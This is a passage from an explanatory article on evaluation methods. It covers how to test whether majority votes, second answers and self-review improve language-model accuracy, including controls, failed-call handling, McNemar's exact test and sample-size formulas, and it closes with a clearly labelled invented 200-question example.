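A vote among models can also score lower than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Comparing the vote with the best model favours the single model, because a user may not know in advance which of the 15 is best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper takes this to mean that the group collectively knew the answers. But this is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

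Answers from different models still overlap less than repeated answers from one model. In Song's review experiment, two fresh reviews by Claude shared 52.2% of the planted errors that either found, while reviews by Claude and another company's model shared 37% to 46%. Adding a second model therefore makes the answers somewhat more varied, but it improves a vote only if that model is accurate enough.

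There is less evidence about changing the wording. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which one model's outputs remained similar despite new prompts and sampling settings. That study measured variety, so a new wording could still help when the model has misread the question. For example, asking "Which price, reduced by 20%, gives 80 euros?" might make the addition mistake less likely than the original wording. Drawing a few answers with each of two or three wordings would show whether the answer depends on the phrasing, provided the wordings ask the same thing.

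### What agreement shows about correctness

When separate draws agree on an answer, this shows that the model tends to give that answer to the question. The agreement is evidence that the answer is correct only to the extent that the model's usual answers to questions of that kind are correct.

In the two-option example, if the model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, five draws all agree on only 9% of questions, and the agreed answer is right 88% of the time. In the mixed case, they all agree on 38% of questions, but the agreed answer is right only 78% of the time, because the model often makes the same mistake five times on the hard questions. These figures apply to separate draws. In the earlier example, where the second solve could see the first, the two agreed 88% of the time, with almost no gain in confidence.

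Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key for others overstated the scores of less accurate models, because the key marked a wrong answer as right whenever both models had made the same mistake.

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If a question has one right answer and five draws give two different ones, at least one draw is wrong, even if the draws are correlated. A three-to-two split is a good reason to look for a test, source or calculation that can settle the question, rather than draw a sixth answer, which would mostly measure the same tendency again.

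## Testing whether a second answer or review adds anything

Someone who often asks a model for a second answer can test whether it helps by trying it on questions with known answers. The questions should resemble the real work and include some the model usually gets right, because asking again can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### The procedure

1. Choose the questions. Before running anything, write down how many there will be, how you will score them and which comparison matters most.
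2. Have the model answer each question once, then save and score these drafts. Use the same drafts in every later step, so that no procedure benefits from a luckier set.
3. Run a fresh solve, a visible-draft solve, a same-session review and a fresh review on every question. For the visible-draft solve and the same-session review, replay the conversation that produced the draft.
4. Whenever a review rejects a draft, ask for a revision in a new conversation that contains the question, the draft and the review. Do this the same way for both kinds of review, or a difference between them could come from the revision step.
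5. Compare the results question by question, with each other and with simply keeping the drafts.

### Controls

A second answer can differ from the first just because the model sampled again. One can control for this by repeating the visible-draft solve with the draft masked by a placeholder, such as the "xx" that Kumaran and colleagues used in the latitude experiment. The difference between the masked and visible versions is the effect of the draft, while the difference between the masked version and the fresh solve is the effect of the extra wording.

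Asking a model to check carefully might also help when the context contains no earlier draft. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tested a self-correction prompt only in conversations that still contained the first answer, and acknowledges that this does not separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the history. To separate the two, it suggests giving the original question and the correction prompt together in a new session.

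Drawing several answers per question, perhaps five, shows how much each procedure varies from run to run. But treating five draws on each of 100 questions as 500 separate questions would make the result look more certain than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for the number of draws per question.

The procedures should also use equal compute. A review and a revision use more tokens than one fresh solve, so a fair comparison is a majority vote over as many fresh solves as fit in the same number of tokens. Each reply should have the same length limit too, because *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that reply length determines whether models that face pushback give in or correct themselves.

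Every procedure being compared needs the same information about the task. If only one reviewer sees the original request, as in Song's comparison of old and new sessions, the result can't isolate the effect of changing sessions.

### Failed calls and unreadable answers

A review that times out does not show that the draft is free of errors. Song audited 540 reviews by other companies' models and found that 14 had failed but had originally been scored as finding no errors. Eight of the 14 came from one procedure, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash was given only the text. Excluding the failures raised that procedure's F1 from 24.6% to 27.0%.

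The reviewer in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) must write "No errors found." if the draft is sound, so an approval is easy to tell from an empty reply. It is best to report the number of failures for each procedure and calculate the results with and without them.

Unreadable answers cause a similar problem. Suppose the model works out that the jacket cost 100 euros but runs out of tokens before writing the final answer line, so the scoring program marks the draft wrong. If the model then writes "100" on its second attempt, the program counts a repair, although the first draft had already reached the right answer.

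Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separate such cases from real changes. As shares of all questions, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (\text{repaired} - \text{damaged}) + \text{gained by reading} - \text{lost by reading}$$

The first two terms count only questions where the program could read both answers. "Gained by reading" means the first answer was unreadable and the second was right, and "lost by reading" means the first was right and the second was unreadable.

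The researchers tested eight combinations of model and task with two sets of prompts. With the first set, revisions often ran out of tokens before giving an answer, so revising seemed to lower accuracy. With the second set, most of the unreadable answers were first answers, so revising seemed to raise accuracy. The part of the change that came from cases where both answers were readable stayed small and stable.

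The researchers tested the explanation by taking the reasoning the models had already written and forcing it to end in a readable answer. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the part that came from readable answers. The main tests used models with at most 12 billion parameters. Two much larger models showed the same pattern, but that evidence is weaker because many of their answers were unreadable.

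### What to score

Most users care about the final answer, but it is weak evidence of the review's quality. The answer can improve because the model ignored the criticism and solved the problem again. It can also stay correct after a bad review, as Gemini's answers usually did in Tanveer's pilot.

Explicit flagging measures the review more directly. It is the share of wrong drafts in which the reviewer names the mistake. But a reviewer can raise this score by criticising everything, and a model that corrects a mistake without naming it gets no credit. Automatic scoring can also give too much credit. In Song's experiments, a finding on the same line as a planted error could count as a match even if it described a different problem.

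The false rejection rate is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer that accepts every draft has a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of wrong drafts it rejects.

Experimenters should record all three scores for every question. If they also want to measure confidence, they should ask for it in a separate copy of the conversation, as Chen, Qu and Wang did in their experiments, so that the request can't affect the revision.

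### Planted errors and the model's own errors

Suppose an experimenter takes a correct draft that says 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 and changes the 100 to 96. A reviewer can find the error by redoing the division. If the model instead reaches 96 on its own by adding 20% of 80 to 80, it has used the wrong method, but every calculation in its draft is correct. A model that made this mistake once could easily accept it in a review.

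Planted errors can therefore make a reviewer look better than it is, and they can also hide leniency toward its own work. In the code-rating experiment, Claude was too generous to its own patches but not to GPT-5's. Someone who tested only with planted errors could miss this and conclude that a new session makes no difference.

The model's own errors are a better basis than planted errors for deciding whether to use a check. Planted errors are useful for showing which kinds of error the reviewer misses, because the experimenter knows what and where each error is. The two sets of results should be kept separate, and both tests also need correct drafts.

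### The paired test

Since every procedure uses the same questions, only the questions on which two procedures differ can show which is better. Let $b$ be the number that only the new procedure gets right and $c$ the number that only the old one gets right. If neither procedure were better, each of these $b + c$ questions would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven:

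$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, as it does for an even split, $p$ is 1.

Two results from Tanveer's 100-question pilot show how it works. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, revision improved 12 answers and worsened none. Twelve coin tosses have 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences, and only one has no tails, so

$$p = \frac{2 \times 1}{4096} \approx 0.0005$$

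When Gemini reviewed its own work, revision improved 9 answers and worsened 3. The number of sequences with at most three tails is 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299, which gives

$$p = \frac{2 \times 299}{4096} \approx 0.146$$

In both cases 12 answers changed between right and wrong, but a 9-to-3 split happens fairly often by chance. In Python, `scipy.stats.binomtest(b, b+c, 0.5)` gives the same values. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this call to compare two language models.

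### How many questions to use

A p-value of 0.146 doesn't show that self-review has no effect. The pilot may simply have been too small. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05, it is

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(s - g^2)}{g^2}$$

where $g$ is the true gain in accuracy and $s$ is the share of questions on which exactly one procedure is right. If the true values matched the pilot, with $g = 0.06$ and $s = 0.12$, then

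$$N = \frac{7.84 \times (0.12 - 0.0036)}{0.0036} \approx 254$$

The exact test requires slightly more questions than the formula gives, so about 280 would be safer. The true gain may also be smaller than the observed one. With a gain of 3 points and the same share of differing questions, the formula gives about 1,040 questions.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses a related formula, $2.8\sqrt{s/n}$, for the smallest gain that a test of $n$ questions would usually detect. For the pilot, that minimum is about 10 points.

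Kotawala warns that ordinary sample-size calculators can give the wrong number of questions for this kind of test. In one example, applying a common correction for pairing to the output of three popular tools gave 515 questions when 1,028 were needed. Results on questions about the same subject can also be correlated, so ten questions about one contract may provide much less information than ten unrelated ones. Allowing for this raised the required number from 432 to 13,621 for one pair of models on a large benchmark.

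Making three comparisons instead of one takes about a third more questions if each comparison has to meet a threshold of 0.05/3. Testing after every batch and stopping as soon as $p$ drops below 0.05 makes a false positive more likely, so experimenters should fix the number of questions in advance.

### An invented example with 200 questions

All numbers here are invented. The model's drafts are right on 120 questions and wrong on 80. A review with revision uses about as many tokens as answering from scratch five times, so the test includes a majority vote over five fresh answers. Confidence is the model's average confidence in its new answers to the 80 questions with wrong drafts.

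| Procedure | Right drafts still right (of 120) | Wrong drafts repaired (of 80) | Total right | Same answer as draft | Draft's wrong value returned | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh solve | 96 | 24 | 120 | 124 | 28 | 61% |
| Masked draft | 95 | 26 | 121 | 122 | 27 | 60% |
| Visible-draft solve | 114 | 7 | 121 | 180 | 66 | 82% |
| Same-session review, revision | 113 | 11 | 124 | 171 | 58 | 80% |
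| Fresh review, revision | 114 | 24 | 138 | 152 | 38 | 63% |
| Vote over five fresh solves | 110 | 24 | 134 | 144 | 34 | not measured |

The masked draft and the fresh solve give nearly the same results, so the extra wording had little effect. Four signs then suggest that a check depends on the draft:

- **Agreement rises while accuracy does not.** Showing the draft instead of masking it raises agreement from 122 to 180, but the total stays at 121.
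- **The same wrong value returns.** The model repeats the draft's wrong answer on 66 questions when it can see it and on 27 when it can't. The 27 matter, because a model often makes the same mistake again without any help from the draft.
- **Confidence rises after a wrong draft.** It is 82% with the draft visible and 60% with it masked, although the model gets fewer of these questions right when it sees the draft.
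- **Verdicts change when only the role label changes.** In an extra run, the reviewer rejects 26 of the 80 wrong drafts under the assistant role and 41 when the same text is under the user role. Rejections of right drafts rise only from 10 to 12, so the reviewer has not just become stricter about everything.

The same-session review repairs 11 drafts and spoils 7, so it does not clearly improve on keeping the drafts ($p = 0.48$). It also shows the first three signs almost as strongly as the visible-draft solve. The fresh review repairs 24 drafts and spoils 6, which is a clear improvement ($p = 0.001$).

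The fresh review may not improve on the vote, though. The totals of 138 and 134 aren't enough for a paired test, which needs the number of questions that each procedure alone got right. Suppose the fresh review alone is right on 15 and the vote alone on 11. Then $p = 0.56$, and the gain over the drafts could have come from the extra tokens instead of the review. With these counts, a test of 200 questions would usually detect a difference in either direction only if it were about 7 percentage points or more.
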